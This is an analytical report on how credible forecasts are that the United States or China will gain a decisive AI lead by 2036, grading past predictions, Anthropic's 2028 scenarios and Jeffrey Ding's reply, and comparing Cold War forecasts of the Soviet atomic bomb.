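# How credible are predictions that one country will take a decisive lead in AI within ten years?

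## What a decisive AI lead would mean

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage that a rival country cannot undo by its own efforts and that lets the leading country settle major disputes on its own terms. Officials, AI companies and investors often predict that one country will soon have such a lead. They nearly always mean the United States or China, whose companies build almost all of the most capable AI systems. People cite these predictions when they argue about chip sales to China and about whether American companies can risk slowing down. The question is how credible the predictions are when they cover ten years or less, up to the end of 2036.

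Part of the disagreement is about what "lead" means. In January 2026, President Donald Trump said repeatedly that the United States was leading China "by a lot". PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* quoted experts who put the lead at months, though they also described a very large American advantage in chips. Trump and the experts may well have had the same facts in mind.

### The basic terms

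A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Researchers and governments have not agreed on a more precise definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, the capacity to cause severe harm and the amount of computation used in training, along with the view that the term is hype. The relative definition is the useful one for comparing countries, and under it the frontier moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise sets no fixed threshold for this reason. A country can therefore build much better models every year without getting any closer to the frontier.

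Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of AI development. American companies develop the most capable chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. One gap in these controls is that American law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, train their flagship models on controlled chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

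Distillation is another way around a shortage of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A developer with access to a rival's model can collect its answers to questions and train on them, at a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts, though it sells the models in question and so has a commercial interest in the matter. One speaker in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, doubted that the United States could fully stop the practice. The speaker also pointed out that distillation covers only part of the training process, and that China still relies heavily on American computing power for the rest.

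The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it, modify it in "unrestricted ways". If a leader publishes its best model this way, its rivals can use that model too.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability. Many predictions of a decisive lead rest on the further assumption that whoever builds AGI or superintelligence first will win, which needs its own argument.

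### Calendar lag, score gap and ratio of inputs

There are three common ways to measure a lead. A calendar lag is the number of months since the leader first had a model as capable as the follower's best one today. A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. A ratio of inputs compares what goes into the models, such as chips, money or electricity.

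Take two invented countries, Avonia and Brevia, on a single day.

| Measure | Avonia | Brevia | Avonia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on an established exam (out of 100) | 93 | 90 | 3 points |
| Best score on a new, harder exam (out of 100) | 55 | 15 | 40 points |
| When it first had a model as good as Brevia's best today | 10 months ago | today | 10 months |
| Advanced chips | 8 million | 1 million | 8 to 1 |

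Both ministers can cite accurate figures and still disagree, with the Brevian minister using the first row to claim near-parity and the Avonian minister using the chip figures to claim that the contest is over.

The two exams show different gaps because Avonia's scores are rising at different rates on them. If the leader's score rises steadily, the score gap equals its monthly gain multiplied by the lag in months. On the established exam, Avonia has gained only 0.3 points a month because its models already answer nearly every question correctly, so a ten-month lag produces a 3-point gap. On the harder exam, it has gained 4 points a month, so the same lag produces a 40-point gap. A score gap therefore means little unless we know how fast scores on that test are rising.

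Real figures diverge in the same way, though they can all be true at once. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" when the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Two months later, Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead. It also cited an analysis projecting that all the chips produced by the Chinese company Huawei in 2026 would together have just 4% of the processing performance of those produced by its American rival Nvidia.

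Input ratios also depend on which input the forecaster picks. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the United States has more chips. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that chips matter more, since cheap power cannot make up for the high-end chips that China lacks. That seems right for now. But even the right ratio is only evidence of which way a lead may go. It does not measure the lead itself, because having eight times as many chips does not make a country's models eight times as good.

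Calendar lag is the least bad of the three measures, and it is the main one used here. It is easy to understand, and it does not shrink merely because a test has become too easy. It still depends on somebody's judgement that two models are equally capable, and usually on public release dates, which can come months after private use begins. A constant lag also represents a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. If progress were three times as fast as today, a ten-month lag would represent three times as large a gap.

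### Ahead, far behind, decisive

People who predict the outcome of the AI contest tend to conflate three claims: that one country is ahead, that the other is far behind, and that the lead is decisive. They often use good evidence that a country is ahead to argue that its lead is decisive.

A country can be ahead by only a small margin. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, claimed in October 2026 that the United States had a "material lead" of about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Even a claim this modest must specify a field. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) reports that the United States leads in software and in agentic models, which carry out tasks with little supervision, while China leads in physical AI. Here, "ahead" refers to frontier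 models unless another field is named.

There is no agreed threshold for "far behind". In late 2026 Qian visited Washington, where several people said that the United States should widen its lead first and could then be more comfortable with slowing its own AI development. They had in mind an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Qian concluded from actual policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". That makes it a poor target, because nobody can ever announce that the country has reached it. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

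Anthropic's paper describes a "commanding" lead as one of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would mean that China could not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030.

This report uses a stricter threshold, counting a country as "far behind" only if its calendar lag is 24 months or more for at least a year. Twenty-four months is the top of Anthropic's range, and the one-year requirement prevents a single brilliant or delayed release from deciding the result. Both figures are judgment calls with no theory behind them. A 12-month threshold would make predictions of a decisive lead more likely to come true, so readers who prefer it would need to adjust the report's verdicts.

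The strongest claim has a longer literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Later writers have tried to make this more usable:

- *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) has a definition in terms of moves: the leader holds an effective countermeasure to everything its opponents could do.
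- In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) the emphasis falls on duration, with a leader that can keep or widen its advantage indefinitely.
- *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contains a military test. A decisive advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten credible retaliation.

The nuclear test is the most concrete of these, and it shows how hard a decisive lead would be to achieve. A country could trail by three years in AI and still have missiles that nobody can stop. A decisive lead, as defined at the start of this section, requires less than world domination but much more than being years ahead.

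How many months would be decisive? Here the disagreement is sharp. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, thinks that "mere months" could be enough if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. In that period a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Bostrom has an example of the same kind. Two projects both need nine months to reach the point where their AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months earlier, it finishes three months before the other even gets to the point of self-improvement. On this view a lead can be decisive although the follower was never far behind in the sense used here. (Whether growth would really run away like this is a question for formal models.)

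The opposing view is that a country slightly behind could still resist the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, and a country that fears defeat can resort to sabotage or even missile strikes before the leader finishes developing its AI. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) cites the precedent of nuclear weapons, which the United States had first without gaining a dominant position over the Soviet Union.

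Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, also draws on the precedent of the atomic bomb in a passage that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang writes that China is behind, "but not by years", and that its laboratories will probably follow closely unless the leader's advantage takes effect immediately. Roggeveen replies that the bomb helped to settle the Second World War, which would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built one first, but that it is much less clear that coming second mattered in the Cold War. The same technical lead can therefore be decisive in one conflict but not in another.

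Whether a lead is decisive depends mainly on whether the leader can turn better models into power that others cannot resist before the follower can copy, catch up or strike. It also depends on how each country uses its models. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services, and it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Decisiveness may also be a matter of degree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the winner's advantage as a variable that runs from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Most forecasts of a decisive lead assume a value close to 1 without arguing for it.

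### What makes a prediction testable

A judge who comes back in 2030 or 2036 needs five things from a prediction:

- a date by which the event will have happened;
- a measure, such as calendar lag on a named index;
- a threshold on that measure;
- a probability, since "likely" and "could" cannot turn out wrong;
- any condition on which the forecast depends.

Few public predictions specify a time horizon, a probability and what would count as a lead. A fairly good one comes from Justin Lin, speaking as head of the Qwen models at Alibaba. In The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, he puts the chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. His prediction has a horizon and a probability, but it doesn't specify what the company would have to be better at. According to Business Today, the Stanford index found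 that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". Depending on how strictly "surpass" is defined, the event may already have happened or may be decades away.

A more precise version of the prediction might give, to use an invented figure, a 15% chance that by the end of 2030 a Chinese model will have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for six months. The research organisation Epoch AI produces this index by combining results from many tests into a single score. One outcome would not show whether 15% was a good estimate. Events to which a forecaster gives a 15% chance should happen about 15 times in 100, so judging the estimates fairly requires many forecasts.

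Conditional forecasts are the hardest to judge, because they can be marked right or wrong only if their conditions come true. Anthropic's forecast of an American lead of 12 to 24 months depends on policymakers tightening controls on compute, disrupting distillation and speeding up the adoption of AI in democracies. If they do none of this and the American lead in 2028 turns out to be five months, the forecast is void rather than wrong, because nobody can observe how large the lead would have been had they acted.

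A conditional probability is also different from the overall probability of an event. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that export controls will tighten, and gives Avonia a 70% chance of a two-year lead if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. The overall probability of a two-year lead is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%, so a headline that gives only the 70% figure roughly doubles the analyst's estimate.

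A forecast's condition needs to be as precise as its outcome. Anthropic describes a second scenario, in which policymakers loosen export controls or fail to build on the current lead, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. The two scenarios together seem to cover most possible futures, so it should be possible to score at least one of them by 2028. But if Congress closes one loophole in the same year that the administration licenses a better chip for export, each side can say that its condition was never met. A forecaster can prevent this by specifying in advance which rule has to change and by what date.

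## Predictions of an AI race winner since 2017

Since 2017, officials, executives and analysts have made at least a dozen prominent predictions about which country will lead in AI. Hardly any include all five details needed to judge them later. The early predictions mostly favoured China, while those made since 2024 are split. Several have now reached their target dates, and even the vague ones can be compared with what happened.

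### Predictions from 2017 to 2021

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan for AI in July 2017. The summary in China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) lists three goals: AI technology and applications that keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally world-leading theory, technology and applications by 2030. The 2030 goal is a target for officials, though people often quote it as a prediction, and it doesn't show how likely Beijing thinks success is. The full text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), also sets targets for the size of the core AI industry, rising from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. An auditor could check those figures, but a country can have a very large AI industry and still trail in frontier models.

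Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business who invests in Chinese start-ups, made the most quantitative of the early predictions in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). According to a review in Fortune (2018), Lee thought that AI engineers now needed only to be competent, and that access to vast amounts of data mattered most. China had more than 800 million internet users, who did more of their daily business on phones than Americans did and so produced more data per person. Lee expected this data, fierce competition between Chinese companies and state support to give China a decisive advantage.

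Lee divided AI into four "waves". According to Fortune (2018), they are happening at the same time but have different starting points and speeds. Internet AI learns from what people click and buy online. Business AI learns from companies' own records, such as customer purchases. Perception AI recognises faces, speech and other features of the physical world, and autonomous AI controls cars, drones and robots. For each wave, Lee gave the balance between the two countries in 2018 and a forecast for five years later.

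| Area | US–China balance in 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | 90–10 | 50–50 |

In 2020 Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar case in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*. They said China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and thought it would overtake the United States in the decade ahead unless Americans mobilised a national effort. As evidence, they noted that Chinese consumers had made $19 trillion of mobile payments in 2018 while Americans had yet to reach $1 trillion, that Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international facial recognition contest, and that China was graduating about three times as many computer scientists as the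 United States. They also cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that the United States would fall to second place in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025.

Allison and Schmidt added two qualifications that have held up better than their main prediction. They expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors throughout the decade. They also wrote that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were a decade of implementation, but the United States would have it if the most significant advances came from breakthroughs.

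In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Schmidt chaired, concluded that China had the strength, talent and ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change. Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went further that October. He told the Financial Times that he thought the contest was already over and that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years.

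### Predictions since 2024

Schmidt's own estimates then kept changing. In May 2024 he told Bloomberg Television that the United States was probably two or three years ahead in AI, which he called a very long time in the industry. That December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. In May 2025 he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, wrote in the New York Times that China was level or pulling ahead in several technologies, including at the AI frontier. He did not define "ahead" in any of these statements. Schmidt is very well connected, yet his estimate of the US lead fell from two or three years to nothing in twelve months, so one expert's impression of today's lead seems a poor basis for forecasting the 2030s.

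Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. He predicted that both countries would have such AI if China could get those chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. He was unsure whether their lead would last, but thought they might make it durable by using AI to build better AI.

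In May 2025 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) compared China and the United States on funding, regulation, talent, diffusion (the spread of the technology), model performance and compute. Its analysts judged that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, so a Chinese lead of a few weeks would not refute the forecast.

In 2025, the annual State of AI Report made the narrower prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* requires the laboratory to reach first place on a broad, widely followed ranking, such as LMArena, where users vote between models' answers, or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The laboratory must also stay visible there after routine updates, and a win on a narrow subtask does not count. This is the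 best-specified prediction of the dozen, although it lacks a probability and does not define "visible".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race". He blamed Western cynicism and regulation, and pointed to China's cheap energy. Within hours Nvidia published a statement in which Huang put China "nanoseconds behind America" and called it vital that America win, but did not say whether he still expected China to win.

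The latest prediction comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, whose analysts published it on 28 October 2026. They forecast that China would lead in 8 of 17 key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), has a headline that translates as "Chinese large AI models will lead the world in 2030". But the analysts also expected China and the United States to lead AI jointly, with neither likely to dominate, and thought that American models might keep a slight edge at the very frontier. They expected China's strength to be in making AI cheap to run, so by "lead" in language models they seem to mean something broader than having the most capable one.

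Al Bayan's *«بلومبرغ إنتليجنس»: الصين مرشحة لقيادة نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030* also reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts expect China to narrow the gap in semiconductors without becoming fully self-sufficient. They expect a price war to keep Chinese AI companies unprofitable until the companies price more rationally, and they do not think success in AI would reverse China's long-term economic slowdown. The analysts forecast rough parity, although the headline alone could suggest a Chinese victory.

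The table below sets the predictions side by side.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Due | Condition | Testable? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Council | July 2017 | China keeps pace, then makes a theoretical breakthrough, then leads | 2020, 2025, 2030 | None | Partly | First two goals arguable, third open |
| Lee | 2018 | Balances in four areas | 2023 | None | Barely, as the ratios have no unit | Directions plausible, but language models missing |
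| Allison and Schmidt | 2020 | China overtakes in applying AI | About 2030 | No American mobilisation | Partly | Open |
| National Security Commission | March 2021 | China could surpass the US | 2031 | Trends do not change | Barely | Open, but trends have changed |
| Chaillan | October 2021 | US has no chance; contest already over | 2036 to 2041 | None | Barely | "Already over" looks wrong |
| Schmidt | 2024 to 2025 | US years ahead, then China level | At once | None | Partly | He reversed his own estimate |
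| Amodei | January 2025 | One leader or two in very advanced AI | 2026 to 2027 | Whether China gets millions of chips | Partly | Open |
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | China unlikely to surpass the US sustainably | 2030 | None | Partly | Open |
| State of AI | 2025 | Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | October 2026 | None | Yes | Not met at the forecasters' last update |
| Huang | November 2025 | China will win | No date | None | No | Impossible to grade |
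| Anthropic | May 2026 | US 12 to 24 months ahead, or only a few | 2028 | Chip controls, distillation, adoption | Mostly | Open |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | China leads in language models, but neither country dominates | End of 2030 | None | Partly | Open |

### Grading the predictions that have come due

Lee's four predicted balances were for 2023. They are hard to grade because Lee never specified whether the shares were of revenue, users, research quality or something else. A judge can at most check whether the direction was right.

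Lee's forecast was probably right for internet AI. By 2023 American companies were copying the short-video recommendations of TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. No one knows whether China's share was 60% or 45%. In business AI the United States stayed ahead, as Lee expected. One indirect sign is that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding reports in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. It's much less clear that the American lead narrowed from 90–10 to 70–30.

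A judge who counts cameras and deployed systems could accept Lee's 80% for perception AI, since China was far ahead in using facial recognition. One who counts general models that interpret images would reject it, citing OpenAI's GPT-4. For autonomous AI, 50–50 is defensible, since both countries had driverless taxis on public roads in 2023. VentureBeat reports that Lee has since said Chinese companies such as Unitree are the furthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots. That supports his forecast a little, but it is his own view of one part of the field, and he gave it after the forecast was due.

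A generous judge could accept Lee's scores in all four areas as accurate. The bigger problem is that none of the areas was specifically for large language models, which became the centre of the contest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American laboratories dominated frontier models in 2023, more because of new methods and enormous amounts of compute than because of consumer data. Even if every score was accurate, a reader who used them to predict who would be ahead in AI in 2023 would have been badly wrong.

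The State Council's 2020 goal is similarly ambiguous. Allison and Schmidt would have said China met it, since they already considered China a peer that year. But no Chinese laboratory then had a language model equal to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. For the 2025 goal, the best candidate for a breakthrough is DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. State of AI reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics exam and 49.2% on a software engineering test, compared with 79.2% and 48.9% for OpenAI's o1. This was a major achievement, and DeepSeek published the model openly. But it is doubtful that R1 was a breakthrough in "basic theory", because o1 came first and R1's main contribution was to show how to train such a model cheaply.

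The Allen Institute's forecast about the top 1% of papers was for 2025. It can be tested because it has a date and a measure, but papers take years to collect citations, so the final ranking for 2025 will be delayed. That ranking would also be weak evidence about frontier models, since the best American laboratories no longer publish much of what they know.

The State of AI prediction is easier to judge because its criterion is clear. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, in The Next Web, reports that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June 2026. The forecasters could have claimed success under a loose reading of "overtakes", but their rule excludes agentic coding as a subtask. When they last updated their page, Chinese models were in the top five on LMArena overall, but none had taken and held first place. This is compatible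 with the Stanford finding in Business Today that the lead has changed hands, because Stanford counted brief changes of lead and the State of AI forecasters do not.

Chaillan's prediction about the next 15 to 20 years can't be tested until 2036 at the earliest, but his claim that the contest was already over in 2021 looks wrong. Almost five years later, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that the top American systems still beat Chinese ones on benchmarks, while Chinese laboratories were winning customers with lower prices.

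Conditional warnings are harder to grade. Both the National Security Commission and Allison and Schmidt predicted that China would or could overtake the United States if America did not change course. America did change course, at least in part, in October 2022, when it imposed broad export controls on advanced chips. Whether or not China has surpassed the United States by 2031, the forecasters can defend their warnings by arguing either that people listened or that they did not listen enough. Such warnings may be useful to policymakers, but they are almost impossible to refute, so they should add little to anyone's confidence that the next warning is right.

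None of the predictions that have come due is a clear success about frontier models.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a paper of May 2026, Anthropic puts a number on the American lead and explains its reasoning. It assumes that transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028. Chinese models are close today even though American companies have far more compute. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese laboratories' talent, their use of smuggled or remotely accessed American chips, and their distillation of American models. As evidence of smuggling, it cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others over servers worth $2.5 billion.

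If this is right, closing these channels would make the Chinese laboratories fall back. Anthropic also argues that the gap would keep growing, because an advantage in chips would lead to an advantage in algorithms. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to make its models efficient. As AI systems take over more of the research, the best models would also help to build their successors.

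In the first scenario, policymakers act on chips, distillation and adoption, and the American lead of 12 to 24 months is still growing in 2028. Democracies then set the rules for AI, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. In the second scenario, policymakers fail to act, and China gains the advantage despite slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper models that run on Huawei and Alibaba data centres abroad.

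Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. Suppose the lag was six months in May 2026, so that the best Chinese model matched the American frontier of November 2025. For the lag to be 12 months in May 2028, Chinese laboratories would have to reach the American level of May 2027 by then. They would cover 18 months of American progress in 24 months, or three-quarters of the American pace. For a lag of 24 months, they would cover only six months of American progress in the same two years, a quarter of the American pace. Stricter export controls make the moderate slowdown needed for the bottom of the range much easier to believe than the near standstill needed for the top.

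Anthropic expects the contest to continue after either outcome, on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. It ranks intelligence as the most important, but in the second scenario the United States loses ground even though it still has the better models.

This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper. Anthropic writes of a chance to "lock in" the lead, and of a cycle in which the lead attracts allies and talent, who then strengthen it. A lead that strengthens itself in this way could become decisive without a finish line. The post announcing the paper also gives a more alarming forecast than the paper does. In the post's version of the second scenario, Chinese companies are "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", whereas in the paper they stay slightly behind.

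The paper is best read as a conditional forecast of a large lead, without a claim that the lead would be permanent.

### Jeffrey Ding's criticism

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University and studies how technologies spread, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. He accused Anthropic of dogmatism and questioned seven of its assumptions. The most important assumptions are about timing. Ding notes that Amodei had predicted transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date had now moved to 2028. Ding says he has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

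Anthropic can partly answer this. It expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2027, so the date may not have slipped. But Ding is right that the rest of the paper depends on the date. If AI changes national power only after ten years or more, a lead in 2028 matters much less. The drawbacks of export controls also matter more, because China would have time to build a chip industry that American controls cannot reach.

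Ding's second objection is that new capabilities spread slowly. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He sees the same pattern in an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. An economy or an army would need much longer to adapt.

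I think both sides are partly right, because the speed of adoption depends on the use. Anthropic can point out that the makers of the Firefox browser used its model Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Finding flaws in software needs no new factories and few new habits, so a lead of a few months could matter in cyber operations. It would matter less for logistics or manufacturing. One reader of the newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will improve enormously within a short time. This seems to be the weakest part of his reply, because AI, unlike electricity, could help to design its successors.

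Ding also disputes that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones. Besides citing China's low use of cloud computing, he argues that it lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between its military and civilian industries. Ding's argument is stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic says only that China gains an advantage if it adopts AI faster, but the paper's second scenario assumes that it does, and the paper supports this with evidence of Chinese policies rather than results.

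He is also right that two scenarios are too few. They may cover most policies, but they leave out a lag of eight or ten months, which is an ordinary middle case, and a world in which stricter controls fail to widen the gap. Ding adds that a purely American or purely Chinese AI industry hardly exists. For example, Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

His remaining objections are weaker or less relevant to who will win. He grants "some validity" to the worry that the Chinese government would get early access to a model like Mythos, though he finds the Chinese rules on reporting software flaws ambiguous. He doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. On distillation, he mostly questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5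 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that does not affect whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation.

### What the forecasters have at stake

Most of these forecasters would benefit if people believed them. Huang sells chips and wants permission to sell more of them in China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on the same chips and wants the government to stop foreign competitors from copying its models. Schmidt invests in AI and defence companies, and his commission asked Congress for large increases in AI spending. Lee's fund invests in the Chinese companies whose rise he predicted. Nathan Benaich, who produces the State of AI Report, is an investor, and Bloomberg Intelligence writes for people who trade shares. China's State Council was setting goals for its officials. Even Ding, who sells no chips or models, has written a book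 whose thesis would be weakened if AI spread in weeks.

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Companies with a stake often know the most, and Anthropic's account of Chinese distillation could be accurate even though Anthropic would profit from a ban. Support from people with different interests helps, and Anthropic tries to provide it by citing executives of Chinese laboratories who complain that they lack compute. However, those executives have a reason to complain, since they would like to buy American chips. Their testimony supports the claim that chips matter to them, which both sides accept, but is little evidence of how many months they would fall behind without those chips.

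The direction of a prediction also doesn't reveal the interest behind it. Huang predicted a Chinese victory while opposing restrictions, and the National Security Commission warned of one while asking for more government action. People can use "we are losing" to argue for almost any policy, and they can do the same with "we are ahead, but only if you act now". This may be why so many of the predictions are conditional and why none of the dozen has a numerical probability, since admitting to a 30% chance would make a forecaster less persuasive.

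Forecasters have also changed their minds about what decides the contest. Lee thought that data mattered most, and China had more of it. Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power", and pointed to China's graduates. Anthropic now argues that talent, data and algorithms are irrelevant without enough compute, of which America has more. Each forecaster picked one input as decisive and predicted that the country with more of it would win. The evidence for compute is much better than the evidence for data was in 2018. But the predictions based on data and talent turned out within a few years to have picked the wrong leader in frontier models, which is a good reason not to base a ten-year prediction on compute.

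## Earlier forecasts of national technology leads: five cases

Few predictions about AI have reached their target dates, and most of those were too vague to grade. Older forecasts about other technologies are easier to judge because their target dates have passed and governments have released many of the original documents. The five cases cover Soviet bombs and missiles, computing in Japan and the Soviet Union, and Chinese manufacturing. Five selected cases can't show how often such forecasts are wrong, and any such selection includes too many famous failures because historians write far more about intelligence disasters than about accurate estimates. The cases do show how the forecasters reasoned and where they went wrong.

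### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and its officials immediately wanted to know how long it would be the only country with the weapon. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that this was easier to forecast than most technology questions because it involved one rival and one device, which the Americans already knew how to build. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than nearly everyone had expected.

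Gordin collected the forecasts of generals and scientists. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traced the official forecasts, which came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's first analytical office. Forecasts given as a number of years appear in the table as dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
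| Groves | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
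| Office of Reports and Estimates | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the American bombs, and knew more about the work than anyone else, but his forecasts were among the worst. According to Gordin, people with more access to secrets generally expected a longer wait for a Soviet bomb. One of those secrets was that the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, had gained control of nearly all the available uranium. In a December letter, Groves (1945) put the share at 97%, but he was counting only output from countries that already mined uranium, and he listed large low-grade deposits separately. Hardly anyone had prospected for uranium before the war, so 97% of current output gave the Trust a much weaker hold on the metal than the figure suggested.

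The official analysts also based their forecast on uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys had found little good ore in the Soviet Union, and from 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment that could help to process it. The analysts inferred that the Soviet programme must be short of uranium metal. In June 1947 they concluded that it had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had needed about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test. Thirty-one months from June 1947 is January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four months before that date.

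The analysts had evidence that their premise was wrong. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody needed that much calcium of that purity except to extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers from July 1947 then showed three rail cars of it going to a known Soviet uranium plant. Steury reports a calculation that the calcium could have supported production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. That was far more than the geological estimates of reserves allowed, but the analysts trusted those estimates.

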